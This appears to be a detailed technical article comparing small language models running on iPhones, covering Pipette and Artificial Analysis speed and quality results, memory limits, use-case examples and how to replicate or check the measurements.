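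Each extra second adds fewer points further down the table. MiniCPM5-1B scores 18 points more than LFM2.5-230M and takes 2 seconds longer. Nanbeige4.2-3B takes 13.4 seconds longer than LFM2.5-2.6B and has the same rounded score, so it must be on the frontier because its unrounded score is higher by less than one point. That lead is within the margin of error, so for practical purposes the frontier ends at LFM2.5-2.6B.

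The frontier also uses the average score, so it can leave out a model that is excellent at one task. For example, Liquid AI compared two small models on an iPhone with a 2,048-token prompt. MiniCPM5-1B took 3.47 seconds and LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct took 4.12, but LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct scored 9 points higher on MATH-500. Only MiniCPM5-1B is on the frontier, though a student might still prefer LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct for math homework.

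The other limitation is that the benchmark fixes answers at 256 tokens, which makes models that write a lot look much faster than they are. On a server, Ling 3.0 Tiny took about 18 seconds to produce a 500-token answer at 160 tokens a second, so it must have written roughly 2,900 tokens, most of them reasoning. At 55 tokens a second, a speed consistent with its iPhone time, the same answer would take 52 seconds instead of the 5.7 in the table.

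### Four steps

1. **Set a memory ceiling.** An ordinary iPhone app probably gets about 6 GB, and the rest of the app needs some of it. Compare the ceiling with the model's peak memory, and allow extra for the KV cache if conversations will go beyond 4K tokens.
2. **Set the longest acceptable wait**, and work out how many tokens each model can write in that time.
3. **Pick the test closest to the task** and ignore the average.
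4. **Compare the models that are left** on that test, then try two or three of them on real requests.

The first two steps come first because they can rule out a model completely, however well it scores. For the second, a rough formula is

wait = prompt tokens ÷ prefill speed + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ decode speed

Liquid AI publishes both speeds for each build. The sum is approximate, but accurate enough to distinguish 6 seconds from 40. If only the end-to-end time is available, a reader can add the time for each token beyond 256 in the answer, or subtract it for each token short of 256.

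If the user will wait at most a minute, the one-minute scores are a better guide than the 16K scores.

In the fourth step, small differences in score don't mean much. On GPQA Diamond, for example, a score of 67% has a standard error of about 3 points. A one-point lead on any test is no reason to choose a model that is slower or needs more memory.

Liquid AI's Pipette dashboard can do part of this automatically. It has filters for maximum memory and latency, and it plots the remaining builds against IFBench, GPQA Diamond or MATH-500. The scores for tool calls and factual knowledge are on Artificial Analysis's results page.

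### Why Nanbeige4.2-3B is slow

The model does use a "looped" design. Nanbeige LLM Lab describes it in the model's technical report, as do two outsiders, Raschka in *Looped depth sharing* and Halloran (2026) in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*. Halloran also ran the model on a Mac and fixed several bugs in its code. When a Hugging Face user asked *Why is it much slower and much more memory hungry* than slightly larger models, the developers replied that looping and the separate caches improve quality but slow down decoding.

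Nanbeige LLM Lab looped the model's layers to get more out of a fixed number of parameters. It tried different numbers of passes through the layers and settled on two, because further passes added little and made training much slower and less stable. It also found that a model trained with the loop from the start did significantly better than an ordinary model converted later.

Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 53.3 on GPQA, compared with 36.2 for its predecessor, Nanbeige4-3B. It's hard to say how much of that gain came from the loop, because Nanbeige LLM Lab also changed the training data between the two models.

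The model's long answers add to the wait. At a middle stage of training, they averaged about 7,900 tokens on questions about long documents and 15,200 on programming problems, according to Nanbeige LLM Lab. At 14 tokens a second, the iPhone would take about 9 and 18 minutes to write them. A later training stage penalized unnecessarily long reasoning, so the released model's answers should be somewhat shorter. Nanbeige still recommends a limit of 131,072 new tokens for reasoning and chat, which would take the phone more than two and a half hours to write.

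This probably explains much of the gap between the developers' results and the independent ones. Nanbeige reports 87.4% on GPQA Diamond, while Artificial Analysis measured 67%. Artificial Analysis used a 4-bit build and a 16K limit, and either could have lowered the score. The developers gave the model far more time than a phone user will.

### Why the LFM2.5 models are fast

Liquid AI chose the design of its models by testing candidates on real devices, according to its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). It compiled each candidate, measured it on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop chip, and threw out any that were too slow or needed too much memory. It then compared the quality of the rest.

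The search repeatedly led to the same simple design, in which most layers are short convolutions and a few are standard attention layers. The convolutions combine each token only with its close neighbors (three tokens at a time), so they need almost no memory of the earlier text. The attention layers connect tokens that are farther apart. Adding more elaborate kinds of layers didn't improve quality and usually made the models slower.

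LFM2.5-2.6B has 22 convolution layers and 8 attention layers, according to its model page, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*. Only the 8 attention layers add to the KV cache. If the model kept the dimensions of its predecessor LFM2-2.6B, with 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 64, each token takes

2 × 8 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 16,384 bytes

which is a ninth of what the hypothetical 36-layer model from the first section needs. A full 16K context takes only 0.27 GB. For this model, the peak memory measured at 4K is therefore a good guide even for long answers.

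A small cache also keeps decode fast as the text grows. On a Galaxy S25, LFM2-2.6B slowed by 11%, from 33.8 to 30.0 tokens a second, when the prompt grew from 1K to 4K tokens. Llama-3.2-3B, which has a standard design, slowed by 35%. The developer took these measurements itself, on a different phone and with an older model, but the formula for the cache predicts the same pattern.

Training explains the other strengths of LFM2.5-2.6B. Liquid AI's launch post, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, describes training a separate expert version for each of several skills, including instruction following, tool use and "knowledge including hallucination control", and then training one model on feedback from all of these experts. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, Liquid AI measured 59.17% and Artificial Analysis got 59% with the 4-bit build, so this skill seems to hold up under both compression and independent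 testing.

Models also learn to decline questions through training. For LFM2.5-8B-A1B, Liquid AI added a stage that rewarded the model for abstaining when a question went beyond what it reliably knew. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* reports that the non-hallucination score rose from 7% in the previous version to 63%, while accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%. The higher non-hallucination score therefore came mostly from guessing less.

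A drawback of LFM2.5-2.6B and LFM2.5-8B-A1B is that they always reason before they answer, and users can't turn this off. Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ling 3.0 Tiny also reason by default, but users can turn it off.

### The two sparse models

LFM2.5-8B-A1B and Ling 3.0 Tiny, the two mixture-of-experts models on the frontier, divide their weights differently. LFM2.5-8B-A1B builds on LFM2-8B-A1B, where most layers have 32 experts and each token uses 4 of them. Ling 3.0 Tiny has 128 smaller experts, and each token uses 8 of them plus one that all tokens share. Liquid AI says it made LFM2.5-8B-A1B a reasoning-only model because each reasoning token takes so little compute.

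The two developers made opposite decisions about the other layers. In Ling 3.0 Tiny, three out of four attention layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, and the fourth stores compressed keys and values. Liquid AI had rejected linear attention in its search as not worth the resources it uses on a phone. Yet both models take 5.7 seconds on the iPhone, so the choice seems to matter little for short requests.

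Sparse models may have less of an advantage with long prompts. On the Galaxy S25, the sparse LFM2-8B-A1B generated text faster than LFM2-2.6B (48.6 tokens a second versus 33.8) but processed a 1K prompt more slowly (85 tokens a second versus 143). Those tests ran on the phone's main processor, while the iPhone tests use the graphics processor, so the difference may be smaller on the iPhone. Prompt speed is still worth checking for an app that sends long prompts and needs short answers.

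### Strengths by test

| Test | Similar tasks on a phone | Notable scores |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | setting alarms, searching messages | Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) 77%, Nanbeige4.2-3B 76% |
| IFBench | writing text to a required format | LFM2.5-2.6B 59% |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | answering factual questions | Ornith-1.0-9B 15% |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | admitting ignorance | LFM2.5-2.6B 79%, Nanbeige4.2-3B 33% |
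| GPQA Diamond | science homework | Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) 79%, Nanbeige4.2-3B 67% |
| MATH-500 | math homework | Nanbeige4.2-3B 96%, LFM2.5-2.6B above 90% |

Artificial Analysis calls Nanbeige4.2-3B the most balanced of the leading models, and the scores support this. It scores within a point of the best model on BFCL and ranks third on MATH-500 and sixth on GPQA Diamond.

LFM2.5-2.6B's scores are less even than its average of 63 suggests. If it gets about 92% on MATH-500 and about 8% of the facts right, its BFCL and GPQA Diamond scores must add up to roughly 120 to produce that average (author's arithmetic). Nanbeige4.2-3B's add up to 143, so LFM2.5-2.6B must be clearly weaker at tool calls, science or both.

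The 59% on IFBench is the highest score of any model that Artificial Analysis measured on the iPhone. Larger models can do better, such as Gemma 4 12B, which scores 73.5 in Nanbeige's comparison. But at the usual 4.89 bits per parameter, that model's weights alone would take about 7.3 GB, which is probably too much for this phone.

The tool-use score of Nanbeige4.2-3B needs a warning. Halloran tested his repaired version on 30 tasks from each of five BFCL categories:

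| Category | Correct |
|---|---|
| No suitable tool, so make no call | 30 of 30 |
| One available tool, one call | 19 of 30 |
| Pick the right tool from several | 13 of 30 |
| Several calls to the same tool | 1 of 30 |
| Several calls to different tools | 9 of 30 |

(Halloran's abstract calls the model "near-perfect at single tool calls", which is hard to square with 19 out of 30.)

These results don't fit the 76% from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis averages three BFCL categories, and Halloran tested two of them, where the model scored 100% and 43%. To average 76%, the model would need about 85% on the third category, multi-turn tasks, which would be surprising because those tasks are harder. More likely, the model did much better at picking tools in Artificial Analysis's setup.

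The software around the model could explain the difference. Halloran found that any system message from an app, even a harmless one, replaces the tool-use instructions the model saw in training. Replies with several tool calls then come out malformed. Pasting the original instructions back doesn't help, because the template adds two line breaks. He also cites a report from llama.cpp's developers that about a quarter of the time the model puts a stray space in the marker that opens a tool call, which breaks the parser. Almost every app sends a system message, so developers should test this model in their own app before relying on its 76%.

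### An assistant that calls phone functions

Suppose an app lets users set timers, send messages and search their calendar by typing a request. The app sends the model 1,024 tokens of instructions and function descriptions, and the model replies with a function call of about 40 tokens. The developer wants the model to respond within 8 seconds and to use at most 3 GB of memory because users will have other apps open.

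The table estimates the wait from the published times, with and without 200 tokens of reasoning before the call.

| Model | Memory | Call only | With 200 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | about 1 GB | 0.9 s | 2.8 s |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 5.7 GB | always reasons | 5.4 s |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.3 GB | always reasons | 7.6 s |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 4.0 GB | 6 s | 20 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) | 6.9 GB | about 10 s | not applicable |

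(The memory for MiniCPM5-1B is a guess from its size, and the number for LFM2.5-8B-A1B comes from a Samsung phone.)

Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) has the best BFCL score, but it needs more than twice the allowed memory and is too slow. LFM2.5-8B-A1B and Nanbeige4.2-3B also exceed the memory limit, which leaves MiniCPM5-1B and LFM2.5-2.6B.

LFM2.5-2.6B only just meets the time limit, and only if 200 tokens of reasoning are enough. Liquid AI limited answers to 1,024 tokens in its own run of ToolSandbox, another test of tool use. The model scored 77.8, slightly ahead of Qwen3.5-9B's 76.4, so it can do this kind of work without very long reasoning. But an answer that used all 1,024 tokens would take between 24 and 32 seconds on the iPhone.

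A third candidate is LFM2-2.6B-Exp, which isn't on the frontier. It scored 45 under the one-minute budget, compared with 38 for LFM2.5-2.6B, so it presumably writes shorter answers. If it has the same layers as LFM2-2.6B, as its name suggests, its memory use and speed should be close to those of LFM2.5-2.6B. A developer could compare the BFCL scores of all three and then try them with the app's real functions. LFM2-2.6B-Exp looks like the best to try first, with MiniCPM5-1B as the fallback if even a few seconds is too long.

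Someone who read only the average would have chosen Nanbeige4.2-3B, which shares first place with 63 points, five more than LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Its BFCL score of 76% also seems to support that choice. But if both models wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before setting a timer, Nanbeige4.2-3B would take about 42 seconds and LFM2.5-8B-A1B between 9 and 12. Under the one-minute budget, Nanbeige4.2-3B scores 18 and LFM2.5-8B-A1B scores 47. Turning reasoning off would cut Nanbeige4.2-3B's time to about 6 seconds, but its scores of 63 and 76% would no longer apply, because Artificial Analysis measured them with reasoning on.

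Any model the developer picks will make mistakes. Even one that scores 77% on BFCL fails roughly a quarter of the test tasks, so the app should ask for confirmation before it sends a message or deletes anything.

### An offline homework helper

A student on a train wants help with math and science and doesn't mind waiting 5 minutes for a difficult problem. The app may use up to 5 GB because the student isn't doing much else with the phone. The closest tests are MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

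In 5 minutes, Nanbeige4.2-3B can write about 4,200 tokens, while LFM2.5-2.6B can write between 9,600 and 14,400. LFM2.5-2.6B can come close to the 16K limit of the main tests, so its published scores are a reasonable guide to what the student would get. Nanbeige4.2-3B leads by at most six points on MATH-500, and with only about a quarter of the 16K tokens, it would probably leave many of the harder problems unfinished.

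LFM2.5-8B-A1B would be faster still, but it exceeds the memory limit and seems worse at difficult math. Liquid AI reports that it scored 42.5% on AIME 2025, a hard math competition for high-school students, while LFM2.5-2.6B scored 51.9%. LFM2.5-2.6B is therefore the best choice for this student.

This is also true when the phone is hot. If the iPhone 17 Pro slowed down as much as the iPhone 16 Pro did in the test described earlier, LFM2.5-2.6B could still generate at least 5,600 tokens in 5 minutes, more than Nanbeige4.2-3B can on a cool phone.

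With 20 minutes per problem, Nanbeige4.2-3B could be the better choice, because it could use nearly all of its 16K tokens and is probably the better of the two at science. The memory for its cache might exceed the 5 GB ceiling at that length, though. Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning) would be better still for a chemistry student, since it scores 12 points higher than Nanbeige4.2-3B on GPQA Diamond. But it needs 6.9 GB, so an ordinary app may not be able to load it.

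MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond grade only the final answer, but a student also needs a correct explanation. For history or literature homework, where facts matter more than reasoning, none of these models is a good choice without reference material.

### A factual question service

None of the tested models is suitable for an app that answers factual questions from the model's memory alone. The most accurate, Ornith-1.0-9B, answers only 15% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. It would do better on everyday questions, but developers can't predict which kind users will ask.

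LFM2.5-2.6B often declines to answer, but most of the full answers it gives are probably still wrong. Suppose it answers 8 out of 100 questions correctly, which is about the rate Liquid AI measured on the public part of the test. With a non-hallucination score of 79%, it would get about 19 of the other 92 wrong and decline or partly answer the remaining 73. Only about 30% of its full answers (8 out of 27) would be right. A model with the same accuracy but Nanbeige4.2-3B's non-hallucination score of 33% would give about 62 wrong answers.

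The service therefore needs a way to look things up, on the web or in a reference work stored on the phone. The model has to write a search query, read the passages it gets back and answer from them. BFCL and IFBench are then the most relevant tests, and how accurately the model recalls facts matters much less. Liquid AI recommends LFM2.5-2.6B for answering from retrieved documents but advises against it for "knowledge-heavy tasks". LFM2.5-2.6B is also small enough to leave memory for the passages.

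Small models are still unreliable at difficult searches. On BrowseComp+, a test where a model must find answers by searching, Liquid AI reports 26.9% for LFM2.5-2.6B and 27.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Simple lookups should be more reliable, but the app should show the passage it used so the user can check the answer. The app should also search for every factual question, not only when the model declines to answer, because most of the answers LFM2.5-2.6B gives from memory on hard questions are wrong.

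### Licences and software support

All the models on the frontier are free to download, but companies must still follow their licences. Liquid AI publishes LFM2.5-8B-A1B under its own LFM Open License v1.0, according to its *LFM2.5-8B-A1B-MLX-8bit*, and MarkTechPost's *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-2.6B* gives the same licence for the smaller model. The launch post for LFM2.5-8B-A1B says developers can deploy it "without restrictions", but a company should go by the licence and read it before putting either model in a product. The Apache 2.0 licence that Liquid AI mentions for Pipette covers only the measuring software.

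Software support can be a bigger obstacle than the licence. Nanbeige's developer tells users to build its modified copy of llama.cpp, and the popular desktop program LM Studio didn't support the model without manual changes. An app developer who wants to use the standard llama.cpp should check that it runs the exact build of the model correctly, including tool calls.

### Newer models

Small models improve so quickly that results from August may already be out of date. Liquid AI released LFM2-8B-A1B in October 2025 and its successor in May 2026. The successor has nearly the same number of parameters, but by Liquid AI's own measurements it scored 56 on IFBench, up from 26, and 49 on the full BFCL v4, also up from 26.

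Several models could succeed the August leaders. Pipette's list of builds includes Ornith-1.5-9B, a newer version of the model that came third. Nanbeige expects to release Nanbeige4.5 later in 2026, with a design that loops only some of the layers. After that, Nanbeige5 is supposed to use linear attention, which should make it faster and reduce the memory it needs for long texts. It's unclear whether any of these would beat 63 points within the same limits.

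The existing models may also get faster. Liquid AI offers a 328-million-parameter add-on model for LFM2.5-2.6B that predicts several tokens ahead, so the main model can check them all at once instead of writing them one by one. Liquid AI reports about 2.6 times the decode speed on Apple chips, with identical answers. If the iPhone got the same speedup, LFM2.5-2.6B could write at least 5,000 tokens in a minute, and its one-minute score of 38 would probably rise a lot. Nanbeige's developers say they are also preparing a faster version of Nanbeige4.2-3B.

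Artificial Analysis's live results page is the place to start when choosing a model now. A new model's quality score there also applies to the iPhone 17 Pro, but its times on other phones don't. To learn how fast the model runs on a 17 Pro, an owner can check that phone's entry or try the model on the phone for a few minutes.

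## Checking the results and repeating them on other phones

Liquid AI ran the speed tests and also competes in them. It makes three of the six models on the frontier (LFM2.5-230M, LFM2.5-8B-A1B and LFM2.5-2.6B) and the top two under the one-minute budget. Rozier's *L'IA sur smartphone*, a French page that tracks the ranking, lists the company's new LFM3-1.7B in first place on 30 November 2026, with an average score of 69.

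A company in this position could favor its own models without inventing any numbers, for example by choosing request lengths or settings that suit them. There is no sign that Liquid AI did this, and its models should do well in a phone speed test anyway because it designs them by timing them on phones. It is still useful to know how much of the ranking depends on Liquid AI's measurements.

### How much depends on Liquid AI's measurements

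Liquid AI's timings affect the frontier and the one-minute scores, but not the average scores, because Artificial Analysis ran the five quality tests itself.

LFM2.5-2.6B would stay on the frontier even if its true time were twice the published 8.0 seconds, because it would still finish before Nanbeige4.2-3B, the only model with a higher unrounded score. LFM2.5-8B-A1B's place is much less certain. It scores 58, Ling 3.0 Tiny scores 59, and both times round to 5.7 seconds. LFM2.5-8B-A1B is on the frontier only if it is the faster of the two, and its lead would be less than a tenth of a second, which is well within the expected variation between runs.

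An overstated speed would also raise a model's one-minute score. Rozier gives LFM2.5-8B-A1B a one-minute score of 52 on the newer iPhone 18 Pro, compared with 47 on the 17 Pro at launch. If the new phone generates tokens about 1.5 times as fast, then 50% more tokens would add about 5 points. Liquid AI would then have had to overstate the model's speed by roughly 25% to create its 3-point lead over Gemma 4 E4B.

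An error that large should show up in a simple calculation. The estimates below (author's arithmetic) add the time to read the weights 256 times at 76.8 GB/s to the time to do the prompt's arithmetic at 2.5 trillion operations a second. Both rates come from the first section.

| Model | Developer | Estimated time | Measured time | Measured ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | Liquid AI | 0.7 s | 0.9 s | 1.4 |
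| LFM2.5-2.6B | Liquid AI | 7.7 s | 8.0 s | 1.0 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | Liquid AI | 4.3 s | 5.7 s | 1.3 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | other | 2.9 s | 2.9 s | 1.0 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | other | 3.7 s | 5.7 s | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | other | 26 s | 25 to 27 s | 1.0 |

(Nanbeige4.2-3B is missing because its loop makes the amount of work harder to estimate.)

None of Liquid AI's models is suspiciously fast. LFM2.5-2.6B comes as close to the estimate as MiniCPM5-1B and Qwen3.5 9B do. Ling 3.0 Tiny is the outlier, taking about 50% longer than the estimate. Its linear-attention layers may run slowly in llama.cpp, or the setup may not suit it. It also competes with LFM2.5-8B-A1B for a place on the frontier, so anyone who repeats the tests should start with these two. The calculation is too crude to reveal a bias of 10% or so.

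### What Artificial Analysis validated

Artificial Analysis says it "independently validated" Liquid AI's benchmarking methodology, including the software and a climate-controlled test site. Its live results page has a similar note about the "measurement process". Liquid AI says Artificial Analysis "reviewed and verified" the methodology, and repeats this on its *Results* page.

All these statements are about the method, and none describes what Artificial Analysis did. It may have read the documentation, visited the lab or timed models on its own phones, which would provide very different levels of assurance. Even if the method is sound, a particular number can be wrong because someone loaded the wrong file or ran one model with an unsuitable setting.

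To settle the doubt, Artificial Analysis would have to buy a few iPhones, build Pipette from the public code and time perhaps ten models without Liquid AI's staff. These should include all six frontier models and some that failed in Liquid AI's lab. It should publish its times next to Liquid AI's, with the spread of each. A few runs with longer prompts and other settings would show whether the models' order depends on the prompt length and settings Liquid AI chose. Artificial Analysis would also need to repeat at least part of this whenever the software changes, as it did in October.

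The open code already answers some of the doubt. Anyone can check that Pipette treats every model the same way, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets outsiders run and change it. Liquid AI's *Coverage and Selection* says that the same selection criteria apply to its own models and everyone else's. The launch list is consistent with this, as only 5 of its 34 models come from Liquid AI, while 6 are Qwen models. (LFM2-2.6B-Exp isn't on the list, although it came second under the one-minute budget, which requires a speed measured on the iPhone. This may be a simple omission, but it makes that score harder to check.)

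However, open code doesn't show that the published numbers came from it. Someone else has to run it to check that, and no outside rerun of the iPhone timings seems to be public. Liquid AI's *Pipette at a Glance* says that all the verified results so far come from Liquid AI's own devices. At launch, Liquid AI described publishing other people's results as "in beta", but the home page of its dashboard, *What model runs best on device?*, says that support for them is still to come.

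### Commercial ties

Artificial Analysis and Liquid AI call their work a partnership. Neither launch post says whether one company pays the other.

The question is reasonable because Artificial Analysis sells services to companies whose models it ranks. On its page for business customers, it offers AI labs "private benchmarking and launch support". A highlights report from Artificial Analysis (2025) advertises a launch package that includes performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation". Neither the page nor the report names Liquid AI as a customer. Liquid AI also isn't among the company's listed backers, who are all individuals, such as Nat Friedman and Andrew Ng.

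Liquid AI has interests in phone hardware as well as models. Its *News and Updates* lists a collaboration with the chip maker Qualcomm, announced on 23 September 2026, to bring Liquid AI's technology to devices with Snapdragon chips. The deal came a month after the launch and has no obvious effect on the iPhone results, but it matters to anyone using Pipette to compare an iPhone with a Snapdragon phone.

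None of this is evidence of a biased result. The companies could clear up the question of money by each stating in a sentence who pays for what.

### How to repeat a measurement

An owner of an iPhone 17 Pro can repeat Liquid AI's tests, but not exactly as they were run in August. The launch results came from version 1.0 of the test software, and Liquid AI's *Replication Guide* covers only version 1.1, which produced the results from 27 October 2026 onward. The phone's current entry on the Pipette dashboard is therefore the right comparison, not the time in the August article.

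The steps are:

1. Find the build in the dashboard's Submissions view. Copy the model file and its revision, the quantization, the llama.cpp version, the settings and the token counts. Most current results use llama.cpp version b11988.
2. Get client release 2026.11.1 and build the iPhone app from source, with the setting `PIPETTE_PRIVATE_THERMAL=1`. The phone has to be a registered development device.
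3. Connect the phone to a charger, clamp a powered cooler to its back and close other apps.
4. Run the test with a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer. Pipette handles the warm-up, the waiting and the five timed runs.
5. Divide the standard deviation by the mean. If the result is above 5%, the run was noisy or unstable, and it's best to repeat it.

Changing any detail from the first step makes it a different test. For example, switching to another 4-bit format or a newer version of llama.cpp can change the speed.

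The second step is necessary because the published iPhone results come from a version of Pipette that reads the chip's exact temperature through private interfaces, which Apple doesn't allow in the App Store. According to Liquid AI's *Device Conditions*, the App Store version estimates the temperature from the phone's motion sensors instead. It starts a run when the estimate is below 38 °C, while the private version waits until the chip is below 36 °C. Liquid AI warns that results from the two versions can differ. The difference is probably small for a request that takes a few seconds on a cooled phone, but a run that starts on a warmer chip has less time before the phone slows down.

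The 5% limit is fairly strict. In the earlier example with four runs of 8.0 seconds and one of 9.0, the standard deviation is 5.5% of the mean, so one slow run is enough to fail. A steady result can still be wrong, because all five runs take place on one phone and the standard deviation doesn't include differences between phones of the same model.

If both the published result and the repeat are at the 5% limit, chance alone could easily put their means up to about 7% apart (author's arithmetic). Differences between individual phones, iOS versions and coolers add to that gap. A repeat that takes 8.5 seconds instead of 8.0 confirms the published time, while one that takes 11 seconds suggests that the setup differs.

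People without a developer account or a cooler can use the App Store version to time two models on the same phone, letting it cool between them, and compare the ratio of the times with the published one. In the results published at launch, Nanbeige4.2-3B took about 2.7 times as long as LFM2.5-2.6B. Heat and the lack of a cooler affect both models, so the ratio should change less than the times. A small lead for LFM2.5-2.6B on an outsider's phone would be a good reason to question the published results.

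### Checking the records without a phone

Readers can also use the Submissions view to check some things without running any tests. According to Liquid AI's *Result Publication Methodology*, the dashboard selects results by fixed rules and normally shows the latest eligible run. Older runs stay in the raw history, so readers can see whether the latest time is typical. They can also check whether other developers' models fail unusually often, because the records include failed tests. Liquid AI provides a snapshot of the data on request.

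Some conditions are missing from the records. No field says whether the phone had a cooler, so outsiders have to take Liquid AI's word for it. Pipette also discards a run if the phone ran short of memory and moved some of it to storage, but only the Android version can detect this. (For its own quality scores, which Artificial Analysis doesn't use, Liquid AI names an Nvidia H100 as the test machine in its launch post and an AMD MI325X in *Pipette at a Glance*. It may have changed machines.)

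### Why the results don't rank phones

Pipette has results for an iPhone and a Samsung Galaxy, so it's tempting to use them to decide which phone is faster. Liquid AI advises against this because the two phones run the models in different ways:

| | iPhone 17 Pro | Galaxy S26 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | graphics processor | main processor (CPU) |
| Flash attention | the app's default | off |
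| Program | runs inside the Pipette app | command-line program that a computer starts |
| Temperature needed to start | chip below 36 °C | hottest CPU zone below 34 °C |

Flash attention computes attention in small pieces, which avoids writing a large intermediate table to memory. It usually speeds up a graphics processor, but Liquid AI found it slower on the Samsung Galaxy's CPU and turned it off. Liquid AI also chose the number of CPU threads to reduce overheating on long runs. Both choices help the Galaxy, so the setup isn't designed to make it look bad.

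The Galaxy also has a graphics processor, but Liquid AI doesn't use it because none of the Android software it tried was consistently faster than the CPU across all the models. The graphics processor could still be faster for some models, so the published Galaxy times are not necessarily the best the phone can do.

In the technology site Beebom's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, changing the processor within one phone affected speed much more than changing the phone. A Gemma 4 model wrote 51.3 tokens a second on the graphics processor of an iPhone Air, whose version of the A19 Pro chip has one graphics core fewer than the 17 Pro's. On the graphics processor of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, the chip in the Galaxy S26 Ultra, it wrote 48.6 tokens a second, a difference of about 6%. On the iPhone Air's CPU, it wrote only 37.0.

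The gap is probably larger for reading prompts than for writing answers, because reading a prompt (prefill) depends more on arithmetic, where a graphics processor has the advantage. A buyer who compared total response times for long prompts would therefore underestimate the Galaxy even more.

Some coverage of the launch didn't mention that a company with models in the ranking had measured the speeds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Artificial Analysis launches independent AI benchmarks for mobile chips* (2026) reported that Apple, Qualcomm and Samsung chips were now on "a public leaderboard buyers can actually compare", and referred only to "at least one unnamed collaborator".

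A fair comparison of two phones would use the same build, the best available software on each phone and the same kind of cooling, or preferably none. Pipette's results show only how fast a model runs on each phone with the setup Liquid AI chose, which may be exactly what an app developer needs if they plan to use llama.cpp in the same way.

### The iPhone 18 Pro

Artificial Analysis's live page now opens with the iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple released in September 2026. Two iPhones are much easier to compare than an iPhone and a Galaxy, because Pipette runs the models on both iPhones in the same app and on the same kind of processor.

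The new phone still has 12 GB of memory, but its A20 Pro chip can read it faster. *«Новый чип A20 Pro — это просто зверь»* (Dexter, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 115.2 GB/s over a 96-bit connection, compared with 76.8 GB/s on the 17 Pro. Models should therefore write text about 1.5 times as fast.

The few available benchmark results fit this very well. The live page presents its results as charts, and Rozier lists some of the numbers for LFM3-1.7B:

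| Phone | Tokens per second | Standard request |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro | 53 | 5.5 s |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 80 | 3.8 s |

These figures are second-hand, so anyone relying on them should check the live page. If they are right, the model generates text 1.51 times as fast on the new phone, and almost all the time saved comes from generating the answer. At these speeds, the 256-token answer takes 4.8 seconds on the old phone and 3.2 on the new one, which leaves roughly 0.6 or 0.7 seconds for processing the prompt on both.

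The same factor gives a rough forecast for the August models. Nanbeige4.2-3B would write about 21 tokens a second instead of 14, and the standard request would take about 15 seconds instead of 21.4. That is still nearly twice as long as LFM2.5-2.6B takes on the older phone. Within the one-minute budget, Nanbeige4.2-3B could write about 1,280 tokens instead of 850, which is probably still too few for most of its reasoning.

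News reports in September suggested a bigger improvement. The developer Adrien Grondin ran Bonsai 27B, PrismML's heavily compressed model, on an iPhone 18 Pro, and Dexter reports that it generated text about twice as fast as on a 17 Pro. None of the reports gives a speed in tokens per second. PrismML had measured about 11 on a 17 Pro Max, so twice as fast would be about 22. The new phone's bandwidth would allow almost 30.

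Bonsai 27B may have gained more than other models because something other than memory bandwidth was probably slowing it down on the older phone, perhaps the work of unpacking its 1-bit weights. A chip with faster arithmetic would help with that, while LFM3-1.7B would benefit mainly from the faster memory. But this was a demonstration, not a controlled test, so newer software or a cooler phone could also explain part of the difference.

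InternetUA's *iPhone 18 Pro вдвічі швидший за iPhone 17 Pro у локальному ШІ* (2026) credits part of the gain to the chip's Neural Engine, Apple's neural processor, which has twice as many cores as before, but that may well be wrong. Grondin makes the app Locally AI, which runs models with Apple's MLX software, according to Willison's *Locally AI* (2025). MLX normally uses the graphics processor, so if Grondin used his own app, the Neural Engine probably had little to do with the gain. Pipette also runs the models on the graphics processor, so the Neural Engine doesn't affect its iPhone results either.

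林 (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro本地AI效能大增 特定模型測試速度達前代兩倍*, rightly warns that the result doesn't mean every AI feature is twice as fast. Other tests of the new phone give quite different numbers. In early Geekbench results reported in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026), the CPU scored 21% to 28% higher than its predecessor. Birchler (2026), in *The iPhone 18 Pro is a transcription monster*, tested both phones with Apple's speech transcription model and was very impressed by the new one. Neither test is much use for predicting how fast language models run in llama.cpp, for which the 50% increase in bandwidth is the best guide.

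The faster chip doesn't allow larger models, since the amount of memory hasn't changed. InternetUA reports that a newer 2-bit version of Bonsai was too large to run comfortably on the 18 Pro.

### Neural processors, MLX and Apple's own models

All the published iPhone results come from llama.cpp on the graphics processor. An iPhone can run language models in at least three other ways, and any of them could be better for a particular app.

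The first is the neural processor, which chip makers design to do AI arithmetic with little power. Liquid AI leaves it out because no software for neural processors supports enough of the models for a consistent comparison. Each kind of layer needs its own code, which may not exist yet for recent designs with convolutions, loops or linear attention. Liquid AI says it's working on this. Some versions of Pipette for Windows and Snapdragon phones can already record how much memory a neural processor uses, but the dashboard doesn't show it.

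This gap matters most for battery life and long prompts, since a neural processor wouldn't remove the memory limit on writing speed. A ranking on neural processors could also differ considerably from the current one, because a model with a standard design might run well on them while an unusual one might not run at all.

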